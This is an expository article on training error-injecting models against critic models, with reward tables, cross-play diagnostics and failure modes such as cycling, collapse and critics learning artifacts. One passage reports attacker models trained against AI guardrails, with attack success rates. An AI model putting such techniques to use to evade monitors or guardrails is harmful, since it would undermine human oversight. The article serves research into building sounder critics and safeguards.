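# Instability, cycling and collapse when error injectors and critics are trained against each other

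## How an error injector and a critic are trained against each other

An AI critic is a model that judges whether a piece of work, such as a computer program, an answer to a question or a single step in a mathematical solution, is correct. Developers use critics to help human reviewers, to pick the best of several answers from another model, and to supply the reward for training that model. One way to train a critic is to pair it with an error injector, a model that puts subtle errors into correct work. The injector earns a reward when the critic misses the error, and the critic earns a reward for judging correctly. If training goes well, the errors become harder to spot and the critic gets better at spotting them.

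### Why anyone plants errors

A critic needs to practise on work already labelled right or wrong. Natural errors, which people and models make without being asked to, take a lot of work to label because a reviewer has to find each one first. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists three more difficulties for step-by-step mathematics: finding the flaws of strong models takes experts, labels from one model's output fit its successors badly, and a single step, unlike a final answer, has no answer key. Planting an error avoids most of these problems, because whoever planted it already knows where it is.

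McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) relied on this when they built CriticGPT, an OpenAI code critic described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. Raters who could see such a description agreed more often about which of two critiques was better. A critic trained only on unmodified code did far worse on both planted and naturally occurring bugs, although GPT-4 did the grading in that comparison.

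Each contractor also had a language-model critic and had to verify that it missed the new bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs became noticeably subtler, and they switched to a newer critic twice during the collection. This was a kind of slow injector-critic loop, with people inserting the errors. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the errors instead, partly because the contractors' bugs differed so much from the errors that language models make on their own.

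Planted errors also let a critic practise on flaws that human reviewers miss, which labels from those same reviewers cannot supply. The contractors who reviewed the test code for CriticGPT reported a median of five years with Python and took around fifty minutes per example, and they still caught far fewer planted bugs than the models did. The team then ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had marked flawless. Where it reported a problem, reviewers who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second rater marked down "flawless" answers that heavily only 6% of the time. (Part of that gap may come from the critique swaying its reader.)

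Newer models can find flaws in real software that people overlook. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) is a benchmark of code review agents. On it, the top five findings of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 covered 64.2% of the bugs that were discovered only after the code had passed human review and been merged. Claude Opus 5 is a general-purpose model, so this is evidence that a critic can find such flaws, but not that using an injector is the best way to train it to do so.

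### One round of training

Most of the direct evidence comes from two published training loops. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) describes Adversarially Trained Process Reward Models (APRM), built mainly on an open model with eight billion parameters. A process reward model is a critic that scores every step of a solution, whereas an ordinary critic might score only the final answer. Self-Play Critic (SPC) also checks mathematical steps and uses a seven-billion-parameter model for both the error injector and the critic.

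A round starts from correct solution steps. APRM takes them from the reference solutions in MATH, a dataset of competition problems. SPC has several open models solve problems and picks random steps from the correct solutions. The injector receives a correct step and writes an altered version of it. In SPC, it first chooses one of five common error types to introduce.

An altered step may still be correct, since the injector can reword it or make a harmless change. The training loop therefore needs a validity check, independent of the critic, to decide whether the edit is an error. In APRM, a rule-based program compares the edit with the reference solution. In SPC, another model finishes the problem many times from the original step and from the altered one. The edit counts as an error only if the success rate is at least 75% from the original step and zero from the altered one.

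Next the critic judges a mixture of edited and untouched work. In APRM, half the steps are untouched, and the other half come from the current injector and its earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If the critic were given only errors, it could get a perfect score by labeling everything incorrect.

Both models then learn from the outcome by reinforcement learning. Each output receives a numerical reward, and the model's parameters are adjusted to make outputs that scored higher than usual more likely and those that scored lower less likely. The model learns only from the scores of its own attempts, not from examples of correct outputs. APRM updates one model for five gradient steps while the other stays frozen, then switches. SPC collects a large batch of contests before it updates either model, and Chen and colleagues ran two rounds of this. Both methods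 add a KL penalty to the objective, which keeps each model near its starting behaviour, and APRM also adds an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output.

The loop removes the need to label each new error by hand, but only once training has begun. Chen and colleagues started both of their models on PRM800K, a collection of steps that people had marked correct or incorrect, and APRM needs a reference solution for every problem.

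Software engineering has similar loops in which a fixer that repairs the bug replaces the critic. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), one model plays both roles and unit tests check validity. A bug counts only if the program runs and fails at least one test. The fixer reads the test output, so it never has to decide whether a bug exists, which is the critic's whole job. Evidence from these loops therefore only partly applies to injectors and critics. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) also scores the injector on difficulty. It penalizes valid bugs with very high or very low solve rates, but less than invalid bugs, so that the injector can still learn which way to adjust.

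A fixed injector could produce errors indefinitely, so training one is worthwhile only if its errors become more useful. *SWE-growth* (2026) provides some evidence that they can. In one code base, a student model repaired the trained injector's bug in two of four attempts, and a stronger teacher model repaired it in all four, which gave the student successful attempts to learn from. The teacher had repaired the frozen injector's bug in only one of four attempts, less often than the student. This is one of a few cases chosen for illustration, and it concerns a fixer rather than a critic, but it is consistent with what McAleese and colleagues saw when their contractors had to get bugs past a critic.

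### What each side earns

APRM's reward scheme is simple enough to write out in full. The last column adds the two payoffs.

| The injector's edit | The critic's verdict | Critic earns | Injector earns | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is an error | "incorrect" (caught) | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| is an error | "correct" (missed) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| is still correct | "correct" | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| is still correct | "incorrect" | −1 | −1 | −2 |

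One of the worked examples from Juneja and colleagues shows the scheme in use. A die carries the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. After the first roll, if the top face is odd, every odd number on the die doubles; if it is even, every even number halves. The problem asks for the chance of a 2 on the second roll. An odd first roll has a chance of 1/3 and leaves the faces 2, 2, 6, 4, 6, 8, two of which show a 2. An even first roll has a chance of 2/3 and leaves 1, 1, 3, 2, 3, 4, one of which does. The correct calculation weights the two cases:

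$$\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac26 + \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac16 = \tfrac29$$

Late in training, the injector wrote a step that got each of those numbers right but then took the unweighted average of 2/6 and 1/6, which gives 1/4. The reference value is 2/9, so the edit is an error. If the critic marks the step "incorrect", the critic gets +1 and the injector gets 0, and the update makes the critic more likely to reject such steps. If the critic marks it "correct", the critic gets −1 and the injector gets +1, and the updates make the injector more likely to use unweighted averages and the critic less likely to approve them. If the injector had only rewritten 2/9 as 4/18, the step would still be correct, and the injector would get −1 whatever the critic answered.

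The same example shows how the edits changed over training. An early version miscounted the odd faces, claiming three and then listing two. A later one doubled every face on the die after an odd roll. The unweighted average came last, and it is the hardest to spot because every calculation in it is correct. The researchers selected this one example, so it illustrates the intended course of training but cannot show how typical that course was.

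The injector's reward of zero for a caught error can encourage or discourage such errors, because this kind of reinforcement learning compares each reward with what the model usually earns. Early on, when many edits fail the validity check, zero is above the average, so the injector learns to make real errors. Once it wins often, zero is below the average, so it is pushed towards errors that the critic misses. If a share *v* of its edits are valid, and the critic misses a share *w* of those (the win rate), the injector earns *vw* − (1 − *v*) on average. If one in five of its edits fails the check, it needs a win rate of 25% for its average reward to reach zero.

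In a zero-sum game, such as chess or poker, the players' payoffs always add to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A general-sum game has no such rule. The totals in the last column of the table are +1, 0, 0 and −2, so APRM is a general-sum game, as Juneja and colleagues point out. But it is closer to zero-sum than that label suggests. On real errors, the injector's reward is always (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the critic's reward, so whatever helps one side hurts the other proportionally. Their interests stop being opposed only on failed edits, where both sides can lose.

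### The model from image generation

Much of the theory about training two models against each other comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a way to produce realistic data such as images. A generator G turns random noise *z* into a sample G(*z*). A discriminator D receives a sample *x* and outputs the probability D(*x*) that it came from the real data. The two pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

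$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator recognises real samples, and the second is high when it rejects generated ones. For any fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs *p*_data(*x*) / (*p*_data(*x*) + *p*_g(*x*)), where *p*_data and *p*_g are the probabilities of *x* under the real data and under the generator. When the generator matches the data exactly, this fraction is 1/2 everywhere, so even the best discriminator can only guess.

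That end point is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own alone. The proof assumes that G and D can be any functions, so its guarantee doesn't extend to real networks. Juneja and colleagues prove that their injector-critic game also has at least one equilibrium, and they argue that a regularised form of the training converges to it. They contrast their general-sum game with GANs, which they treat as zero-sum. However, the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, had already explained that the usual version is not zero-sum, because it gives the generator a different objective to keep it learning while it is losing.

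The injector resembles a GAN's generator and the critic resembles its discriminator, but the goal of training is different. People train a GAN to get a good generator, whereas they train an injector and critic together to get a good critic, and the injector exists to give it practice. A GAN ideally ends with a discriminator that can only guess, which would be a failure here. That failure should be avoidable in principle because, unlike a generated image, which can become indistinguishable from a real one, an injected error that became indistinguishable from a correct step would be a correct step, and a sound validity check would reject it as an injected error.

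### Five ways the training fails

- Overpowering: one side wins so often that neither model gets a useful training signal.
- Invalid wins: the validity check passes a harmless edit as an error, so the injector earns a reward for it and the critic loses one for judging rightly.
- Cycling: the two models move through the same error types again and again without lasting progress.
- Injector collapse: the injector narrows to a small family of flaws, the counterpart of what GAN researchers call mode collapse.
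- Artifacts: the critic learns traces of how the injector makes errors and then misses natural ones, a risk in line with what Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found when models that had practised on synthetic errors did markedly worse at correcting their own.

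## Why win rates alone cannot show whether training is working

The injector's win rate depends on both models, and both change from one round to the next. If it stays at 50% for a whole run, the errors may be getting subtler while the critic improves at the same pace, which is the purpose of the training. But the models may instead be cycling, with the critic relearning to spot errors that it used to catch. Or both may be getting worse, with the injector making clumsier errors and the critic checking less carefully.

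A flat win rate is even less informative under some reward schemes. With the difficulty penalties in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, the injector's reward favours a steady, middling solve rate, regardless of how either model's skill changes. A stricter definition of winning doesn't solve the problem either. In *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025), another injector-critic loop, the critic earns part of its reward only if its diagnosis lets a third model correct the answer. That is harder than giving the right verdict, but the critic's score still depends on which injector it faces.

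### Testing against earlier opponents

Researchers in competitive coevolution met this problem long before anyone trained language models this way. They evolve two populations of programs, and the programs that do best against the other population reproduce. Cliff and Miller, who evolved simulated pursuers and evaders, proposed a test in *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995). The Red Queen, in *Through the Looking-Glass*, has to keep running to stay where she is.

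After a run, the researcher takes the best individual from each generation and plays it against the best opponent from its own generation and every earlier one. The results go into a grid of shaded cells. Steady progress makes the shading change smoothly, because the oldest opponents are the easiest to beat. Regular cycling produces diagonal bands, because an individual beats its recent opponents, loses to those from a few generations earlier and beats some even older ones.

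Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, tried the test on rock-paper-scissors, where they expected cycling. They evolved two populations of 20 players for 256 generations. Whenever one population came to favour rock, the other moved towards paper, and a full cycle took about 40 generations. The grid had the expected bands, which became clear once they blurred the image.

Published grids were much messier. Of the 22 that Cartlidge and Bullock found, eight showed progress and four showed none. The other ten were a tartan of irregular blocks, and none had regular bands. Cartlidge and Bullock showed that random drift, as well as cycling, can produce this tartan, which some researchers had taken as a sign of cycling. They recommended keeping a problem-specific record alongside the grid. In their game, they marked each generation in which the best player on one side mostly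 chose paper or the best player on the other mostly chose rock. For an injector and a critic, the equivalent would be a log of the error types that the injector uses at each checkpoint.

### A cross-play table, worked through

The same test can be run on an injector and a critic with a cross-play table, which gives the win rate of every injector checkpoint against every critic checkpoint. The next two tables show invented runs with three checkpoints per side. In both, the win rate during training (the diagonal, in bold) is always 50%.

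Run A:

| | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injector 1 | **50%** | 30% | 15% |
| Injector 2 | 70% | **50%** | 30% |
| Injector 3 | 85% | 70% | **50%** |

Run B:

| | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injector 1 | **50%** | 25% | 75% |
| Injector 2 | 75% | **50%** | 25% |
| Injector 3 | 25% | 75% | **50%** |

Each row keeps the injector fixed while the critic changes. In run A, the first injector's win rate falls from 50% to 30% to 15%, so each critic is better than the last at catching the same errors. Each column keeps the critic fixed while the injector changes. The first critic misses 50%, then 70%, then 85% of errors, so the errors are getting harder and the injector has improved too.

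In run B, the second critic has learned to catch the first injector's errors, but the third critic has forgotten how and misses 75% of them. The injector would now benefit from returning to its original errors, which would start the cycle again.

The top right cell alone would not distinguish cycling from joint decline. If both models were getting worse, the first injector might win 70% of the time against the second critic and 85% against the third. In run B, the first injector wins only 25% of the time against the second critic (the cell next to the diagonal), so the critic did learn something before losing it.

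Real tables are noisier. With 100 injected errors per cell, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the gap between 15% and 75% would be clear, but one between 45% and 50% could easily be noise. Three checkpoints are also too few to tell a repeating cycle from drift.

The fullest published examples come from loops in which one model attacks another model's safeguards. *FORK* (2026) tests four attacker checkpoints against five checkpoints of a guardrail, which is meant to keep an AI system from being exploited. Averaged over all the attackers, the attack success rate fell from 51.0% against the initial guardrail to 36.5% after its first update and 32.7% after its second. Two more updates brought no further gain. The third attacker was the strongest against the first three guardrails, but the second attacker was the strongest against the fourth. A record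 of results between current opponents alone would have missed that. These results come from the 65 pairs used in training, so they don't show how the guardrail would handle new attacks. In *GPT-Red* (2026), later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every defender checkpoint, which is the pattern down the columns of run A.

### Four further measurements

Even a perfect cross-play table covers only the opponents that one run produced. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish progress against current competitors (local), past ones (historical) and new ones (global). They report that competitive coevolution experiments up to then had shown no evidence of long-term global progress, and that the most common outcome was a cycle of abandoned and rediscovered strategies. The diagonal of a cross-play table measures none of the three reliably, and the whole table can establish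 historical progress at most. Four other measurements cover what the table misses.

**Recall on natural errors held out of training** is the share of those real mistakes that the critic catches. It helps show whether the critic has learned to detect artifacts of the injected errors instead of real mistakes. *ATGen* (2025), which trains a model to write tests that expose faulty code, warns that if another model is asked to write code that passes one test but is still wrong, the trained model may learn to find artificial flaws instead of realistic ones. Errors from models not used in training make the best test. Chen and colleagues used ProcessBench, which has solutions from 12 language models, and held-out steps from PRM800K, their own starting data.

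**Recall on untouched correct work** is the share of correct work that the critic approves. A critic that objects to nearly everything scores low on it. Math-Shepherd, an older process reward model that Chen and colleagues tested for comparison, caught 98.8% of the errors in the DeltaBench benchmark but approved only 7.7% of the correct steps. The average of recall on correct work and recall on errors can also mislead. On the same benchmark, Chen and colleagues' own critic raised its average from 54.9% to 60.5% over two rounds, even though its recall on errors fell from 64.0% to 52.8%.

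*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) pools the findings of repeated code audits and reports a false-positive rate with every recall figure, because extra findings bring more false alarms. *FORK* includes a similar check. Every guardrail checkpoint still completed between 81.5% and 85.6% of harmless tasks, so the lower attack success rate did not come from blocking everything.

**The spread of injected errors over types** exposes injector collapse. If a share $p_i$ of the errors belongs to type $i$, the entropy of the mix is

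$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose there are five types of error. If each makes up 20% of the errors, $H$ is 2.32 bits, the maximum. If 80% are calculation errors and the other four types have 5% each, $H$ falls to 1.12 bits. The effective number of types, $2^H$, drops from 5 to about 2.2.

Entropy depends on the list of types, and a type such as "calculation error" could cover one trick or many. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) avoids a fixed list by turning each attack into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and looking for clusters. The attacks gathered into a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, when the attacker trained alone, but stayed varied when it trained together with the defender. For injected errors, though, this method could group by subject instead of by flaw,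 so the same sign error might land in different clusters in a geometry problem and an algebra problem.

**The share of edits that pass the validity check** shows when an injector is failing to make errors. The win rate can hide this failure because it counts only valid errors. If the win rate stays at 50% while the share of valid edits drops from 80% to 20%, the number of real errors the critic misses per 100 edits falls from 40 to 10. A high pass rate is not enough, because the check may be wrong and edits that pass it may still be poor training material for the critic. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, an injector rewarded only through unit tests could drift towards bugs that were valid by the tests but unrealistic.

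### Which pattern marks which failure

The table below shows what each failure should look like. The patterns are predictions based on how the failures work, because no published experiment has deliberately caused each one and measured all five columns.

| | Cross-play table | Recall on natural errors | Recall on correct work | Spread over types | Share passing the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
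| Progress | Each side beats the other's earlier checkpoints | Rises | Holds or rises | Holds | Holds or rises |
| Overpowering | Diagonal near 0% or 100% | Stalls | Stalls | No fixed pattern | No fixed pattern |
| Invalid wins | New injectors beat old and new critics | No fixed pattern | Falls | May narrow | High or rising |
| Cycling | Old injectors beat new critics again | Rises and falls | No fixed pattern | Often narrow at each checkpoint, wide over the run | Holds |
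| Injector collapse | New critics gain mainly on the newest injectors | Stalls, except on a few types | No fixed pattern | Narrow at each checkpoint and over the run | Holds |
| Artifacts | Looks like progress by the critic | Stalls or falls | No fixed pattern | No fixed pattern | Holds |

An injector win rate near zero can mean that the critic has overpowered the injector or that it has found an artifact in the injected errors. Testing the critic on natural errors distinguishes the two cases, because a critic that wins through skill should also catch many of those errors.

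Injector collapse and artifacts both leave a critic that is good at catching injected errors and weak on natural ones. Breaking down the natural errors by type helps distinguish the two causes. Suppose the injector makes almost only arithmetic slips. If the critic catches natural arithmetic slips but misses other errors, the injector's range is too narrow. If it misses natural arithmetic slips too, it has probably learned to detect traces the injector leaves. Both problems can occur in the same run.

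Invalid wins can look like real progress by the injector, because both raise the win rate and the pass rate. The critic's recall on correct work will eventually fall, but only after the faulty rewards have taught it to reject good work. Reading a sample of the injector's winning edits would catch the problem sooner.

### What the published loops measure

Neither of the two main injector-critic papers includes all of these measurements.

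| Measurement | SPC (Chen and colleagues) | APRM (Juneja and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate during training | Yes | No |
| Cross-play table | A few cells | No |
| Recall on natural errors | After each round; separate figures on two of three benchmarks | Final critic only |
| Recall on correct work | After each round; separate figures on two of three benchmarks | No separate figure |
| Spread over error types | No | No |
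| Share passing the validity check | Yes: from 21.5% to 33.6% | No |

Chen and colleagues measured more, and their few cross-play tests led them to change how they ran the second round. But they didn't test the final critic against the first injector, which would show whether the critic had forgotten how to catch that injector's errors. On ProcessBench, the source of their headline result, they give only the average of the two recalls. Their injector names an error type before each edit, so they could have measured the spread of error types with little more than counting.

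Juneja and colleagues judge their critic mostly by how many problems a language model solves with its guidance. On average, the model solved 3.4 percentage points more than with the best competing critic. That is good evidence that the critic is useful, but it doesn't show whether training was still making progress when it stopped. They also compared the finished critic with human labels and found that it had the highest accuracy, precision and recall of the methods they tried. They included earlier injector checkpoints in training to prevent forgetting, but without a cross-play table there is no direct evidence that this worked.

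## When one side overpowers the other

A small lead can grow quickly when two models train against each other. In SPC, the first injector fooled the first critic with 20.6% of its valid errors. After one round of training, the injector fooled that same critic 32.5% of the time. But the critic improved more, so the new injector fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time. When Chen and colleagues trained a critic on data from this lopsided game, its accuracy was almost five points lower than before.

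They suspected that the critic had little left to learn from an opponent it nearly always beat. A calculation supports part of that explanation and shows how one-sided a game must be before the loss becomes serious.

### How the training signal fades

The winner of an SPC contest earns +1 and the loser earns −1. If the injector's win rate is *w*, its average reward is 2*w* − 1. The difference between a reward and this average (the advantage) sets how strongly the update pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. A win lies 2(1 − *w*) above the average, and a loss lies 2*w* below it. The average size of the advantage is therefore

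$$w \cdot 2(1-w) + (1-w) \cdot 2w = 4w(1-w)$$

The variance of the reward has the same value, 1 − (2*w* − 1)², because every reward squares to 1. It peaks at 1 when the two sides are evenly matched. Swapping *w* for 1 − *w* does not change it, so the critic's signal fades as fast as the injector's, even though the critic is winning.

Many newer methods make a narrower comparison. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the update compares each attempt with the average of its group. For a critic, a group might be four verdicts on one altered step. If all the attempts win or all of them lose, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. With *n* attempts, the chance of a mixed group is

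$$1 - w^n - (1-w)^n$$

| Injector's win rate | Variance of the reward | Mixed groups, four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 88% |
| 32.5% | 0.88 | 78% |
| 13.2% | 0.46 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.04 | 4% |

At a win rate of 1%, 24 groups in 25 contain only losses, so they produce no update and waste computing time. The remaining groups still produce full-sized updates, because GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group. But the few successes behind these updates can be misleading. An injector that wins 1% of 500 contests has five wins to learn from, and the update reinforces whatever those five have in common, whether that is a subtle flaw or an odd turn of phrase.

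The table assumes that every error has the same chance of fooling the critic. But a win rate of 13.2% could also mean that about one error in eight fools the critic every time and the rest never do, in which case no group is mixed. The formula for the share of mixed groups is concave in *w*, so any variation in difficulty lowers the true share of mixed groups, and the percentages in the last column are upper limits.

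An early diagnostic test in *SWE-growth* shows how far below the limit a real loop can fall. A fixer made four attempts at each of 63 injected bugs. It failed every attempt on 47, succeeded every time on three and had mixed results on 13, or 21%. Its overall solve rate was between 10% and 20%, depending on how the mixed results split. At that solve rate, between 34% and 59% of the bugs would have had mixed results if all had been equally hard. The actual share was lower because most of the bugs were too hard for the fixer. SPC has no equivalent count for its critic.

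### The same failure in image generators and simulated evolution

GAN researchers met a version of this problem early. In the original objective, the generator tries to lower log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output for a generated sample. The discriminator computes D by passing a raw score through a sigmoid function, and the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to that score is −D. The slope has size 0.5 when the discriminator is undecided (D = 0.5), but only 0.01 when it is confident that the sample is fake (D = 0.01). The generator therefore gets the smallest gradient when its samples are worst. To address this, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the generator maximise log D instead, which has a slope of 1 − D, or 0.99 when D is 0.01.

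Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, traced the trouble to the images themselves, not just the choice of formula. Real and generated images each fill only a thin slice of the space of all possible images, and the two slices barely overlap. A discriminator can therefore separate them perfectly, and its output is flat around each sample, so a small change to a fake doesn't affect that output. They proved that when the discriminator is within a distance ε of the perfect one, the generator's gradient under the original objective is smaller than *M*ε/(1 − ε), where *M* limits how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. When they froze a generator and trained a new discriminator against it, the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 steps. They also found that maximising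 log D instead makes the generator's updates large and erratic.

The injector's signal disappears for a different reason. The injector writes text and gets back only a score, so no gradient passes to it from the critic. It learns from differences in score between its attempts, and when the critic catches every error, there are none. Applying a new formula to the same verdicts would not help, because identical verdicts would still produce identical scores. A finer score might help if it could rank one caught error above another.

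Simulated evolution is closer to the injector's situation, because it also learns only from scores. Researchers in competitive coevolution call the problem disengagement. When every member of one population beats every member of the other, the members within each population all have the same score, so selection can't favor any of them and both populations drift at random.

### Self-Play Critic's second round

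Chen and colleagues built both models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Injector 0 and critic 0 are the versions fine-tuned on examples, and injector 1 and critic 1 came out of the first round of self-play. During that round, the critic wrote four critiques of each valid error. When some were right and others wrong, the team trained the critic on a pair containing one of each. This training raised the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench (the average of its recall on correct steps and on errors) from 70.8% to 76.8%. Without the pairs, it reached 75.0%.

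For the second round, they compared two ways of generating new data, mixing it with the data from round one in both cases.

| Second-round game | Injector's win rate | Accuracy of the resulting critic |
|---|---|---|
| Injector 1 against critic 1 | 13.2% | 72.0% |
| Injector 1 against critic 0 | 32.5% | 77.7% |

This is the most direct evidence that overpowering harms an injector-critic loop, but the two games differed in more than win rate. For the balanced game, Chen and colleagues restarted training from critic 0 instead of continuing from critic 1. They describe no restart for the lopsided game. If the lopsided game's critic did continue from critic 1, it trained on the first round's data a second time, which would fit their other explanation, overfitting.

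The restart also affected whose critiques the model learned from. In the balanced setting, critic 0 was the model being trained and wrote all the critiques. In the lopsided setting, critic 0 and critic 1 each wrote some of the critiques, so at least part of the data came from a model other than the one being trained. The algorithm corrects for this mismatch by reweighting the samples, but the correction adds noise. Training critic 0 on the lopsided data and critic 1 on the balanced data would separate these effects.

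The drop to 72.0% is good evidence that the lopsided setting went wrong. ProcessBench has 3,400 steps, so the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, and the drop is too large to be explained by which steps the benchmark happens to include. The rise from 76.8% to 77.7% is weak evidence that the balanced setting helped, because it could easily be noise. It could also come from the amount of training data, since critic 1 and critic 2 both started from critic 0, but critic 1 trained on 6,400 samples and critic 2 on 13,200.

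The variance formula cannot explain the drop either. Chen and colleagues trained the critic on equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts, so the variance of the reward was 1 regardless of the win rate. The formula for mixed groups is more relevant, because only an error with both right and wrong critiques can supply a pair. At most 43% of the errors could do so in the lopsided game, compared with 78% in the balanced one. The lopsided game's pairs therefore came from a narrower set of errors, which would make overfitting more likely.

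Rebalancing the data moves the burden of a lopsided game to data collection. The injector's training set needed 2,000 edits that were valid and fooled the critic. In tests with one of the solver models, 21.5% of injector 0's edits were valid, and 20.6% of those fooled critic 0, or about one edit in 23 overall. At that rate, collecting 2,000 such edits takes about 45,000 attempts. If the critic missed only 13.2% of valid errors, it would take about 70,000.

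A low win rate for the injector can also mean that the critic has become more likely to call any step wrong. On the test steps from PRM800K, critic 1 caught 86.1% of the errors, up from 74.2% for critic 0, but its recall on correct steps fell from 67.8% to 59.4%. An injector would lose more often to such a critic even if the critic were no better at distinguishing correct steps from incorrect ones. The shift went the other way on DeltaBench, but the PRM800K result is more relevant because the self-play problems came from PRM800K's training set.

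A related experiment suggests that an even game may not be enough for the model to improve. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a prover model to defend its solutions to maths problems. A misleading critic invents a flaw in a correct solution, while a helpful critic points out a real flaw in a wrong one. The prover must decide whether to change its answer without knowing which critic it faces. With training, its success in resisting an under-trained misleading critic rose from 24.0% to 56.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the small or absent gain from a single round to the weakness of that critic. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 49.4% on a set of 500 competition problems before training, 49.0% after one round and 51.7% after two.

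However, 56.3% is close to an even contest, and even at 24% the variance of a ±1 reward would be 0.73, so a shortage of mixed outcomes cannot explain why the first round produced so little improvement. The early critic's objections may have been too crude to be useful for training, however often they worked. The smaller model in the study, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, showed the opposite pattern, improving from 55.4% to 57.6% in the first round and falling back to 56.1% in the second.

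### Holding back the stronger side

Which side gets ahead seems to depend on the task. In SPC the critic led from the start, and the injector in *Hide and Seek with LLMs* also had trouble writing subtle errors at first. In *SWE-growth* the fixer was the weaker side. This makes sense, because it is hard to hide an error from a reader who is looking for one, but breaking a program is easier than repairing it. The pattern rests on three systems, though, so a team starting a new loop would have to measure the first few win rates before deciding which side to help.

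One way to help the weaker side is to let it learn faster, through more updates, a higher learning rate or a looser KL penalty. The original GAN training procedure allows several discriminator updates for each generator update, although Goodfellow and colleagues used one in their experiments. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* uses a KL penalty weight of 0.01 for the injector and 0.04 for the model that diagnoses its errors, which lets the injector move further from its starting behaviour. The team chose the lower weight because the injector started slowly, but they did not test equal weights.

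SPC's second round comes closest to testing unequal updates. The game between injector 1 and critic 0 is the one that would have followed round one if only the injector had trained. The table therefore also compares updating both sides with updating only the injector, though the same doubts about the restart apply.

SPC also shows the limit of this remedy. A weaker opponent can keep the game even for a while, but the gap returns unless the injector catches up. Injector 2 made more valid edits than injector 1, but a slightly smaller share of them fooled critic 0 (30.3% against 32.5%). Since critic 2 is at least as accurate as critic 1 on ProcessBench, a third round between injector 2 and critic 2 would probably start as lopsided as the game that Chen and colleagues abandoned. The loop is meant to produce a strong critic, and each round in which the critic doesn't improve delays that.

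### Paying the injector for middling difficulty

Another approach is to change what the injector wants. Cartlidge and Bullock did this for simulated evolution in a second paper from 2004, *Combating Coevolutionary Disengagement by Reducing Parasite Virulence*. Their model was biological: a parasite that kills all its hosts leaves itself nothing to live on. They divide each competitor's wins by the highest number of wins in its population, which gives a score *x* between 0 and 1, and then pay

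$$f(x) = \frac{2x}{v} - \frac{x^2}{v^2}$$

The virulence *v* lies between 0.5 and 1, and the reward peaks when *x*, a competitor's wins as a fraction of the leader's, equals *v*. With *v* = 1, the competitor with the most wins gets the highest reward, as usual. With *v* = 0.75, the highest reward (1) goes to a competitor with three quarters as many wins as the leader. The leader gets 0.89, the same as a competitor with half as many wins. Populations selected this way were less likely to disengage from their opponents, in both simple and complex problems.

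SSR, the bug-injection method in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, applies the same idea to language models. A repairer makes eight attempts at each bug, and the injector's reward depends on the share *s* that succeed:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the validity check} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

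A bug that the repairer fixes once in eight attempts earns 0.775. One that it fixes four times earns 0.1, and one that it never fixes earns −0.8. The best possible outcome is therefore one successful repair away from a heavy penalty. Since the injector can influence only how hard a bug is, and not how eight particular attempts turn out, what matters is its expected reward. For a bug with a true solve rate *p*, this is

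$$1 - 1.8\left[\,p + (1-p)^8\,\right]$$

The expression is largest when (1 − *p*)⁷ = 1/8, so *p* is about 0.26, slightly above the optimum of around 0.2 stated in the paper. At 0.26, 91% of groups of eight attempts are mixed, so an injector that hits this target would give the repairer plenty of useful comparisons.

The SSR team found that the difficulty reward made little difference. They compared it with a simpler one that gave +1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, whatever its difficulty. The difficulty reward did slightly better on 1,231 real software issues, by a margin they call largely negligible. They suggest that the injector learns little from a single noisy number about what makes a bug hard. The reward is indeed noisy, since a bug of exactly the right difficulty will defeat all eight attempts about one time in eleven, and the injector then receives −0.8. They also point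 out that a repairer loses some efficiency on bugs that are too easy or too hard but isn't harmed by them.

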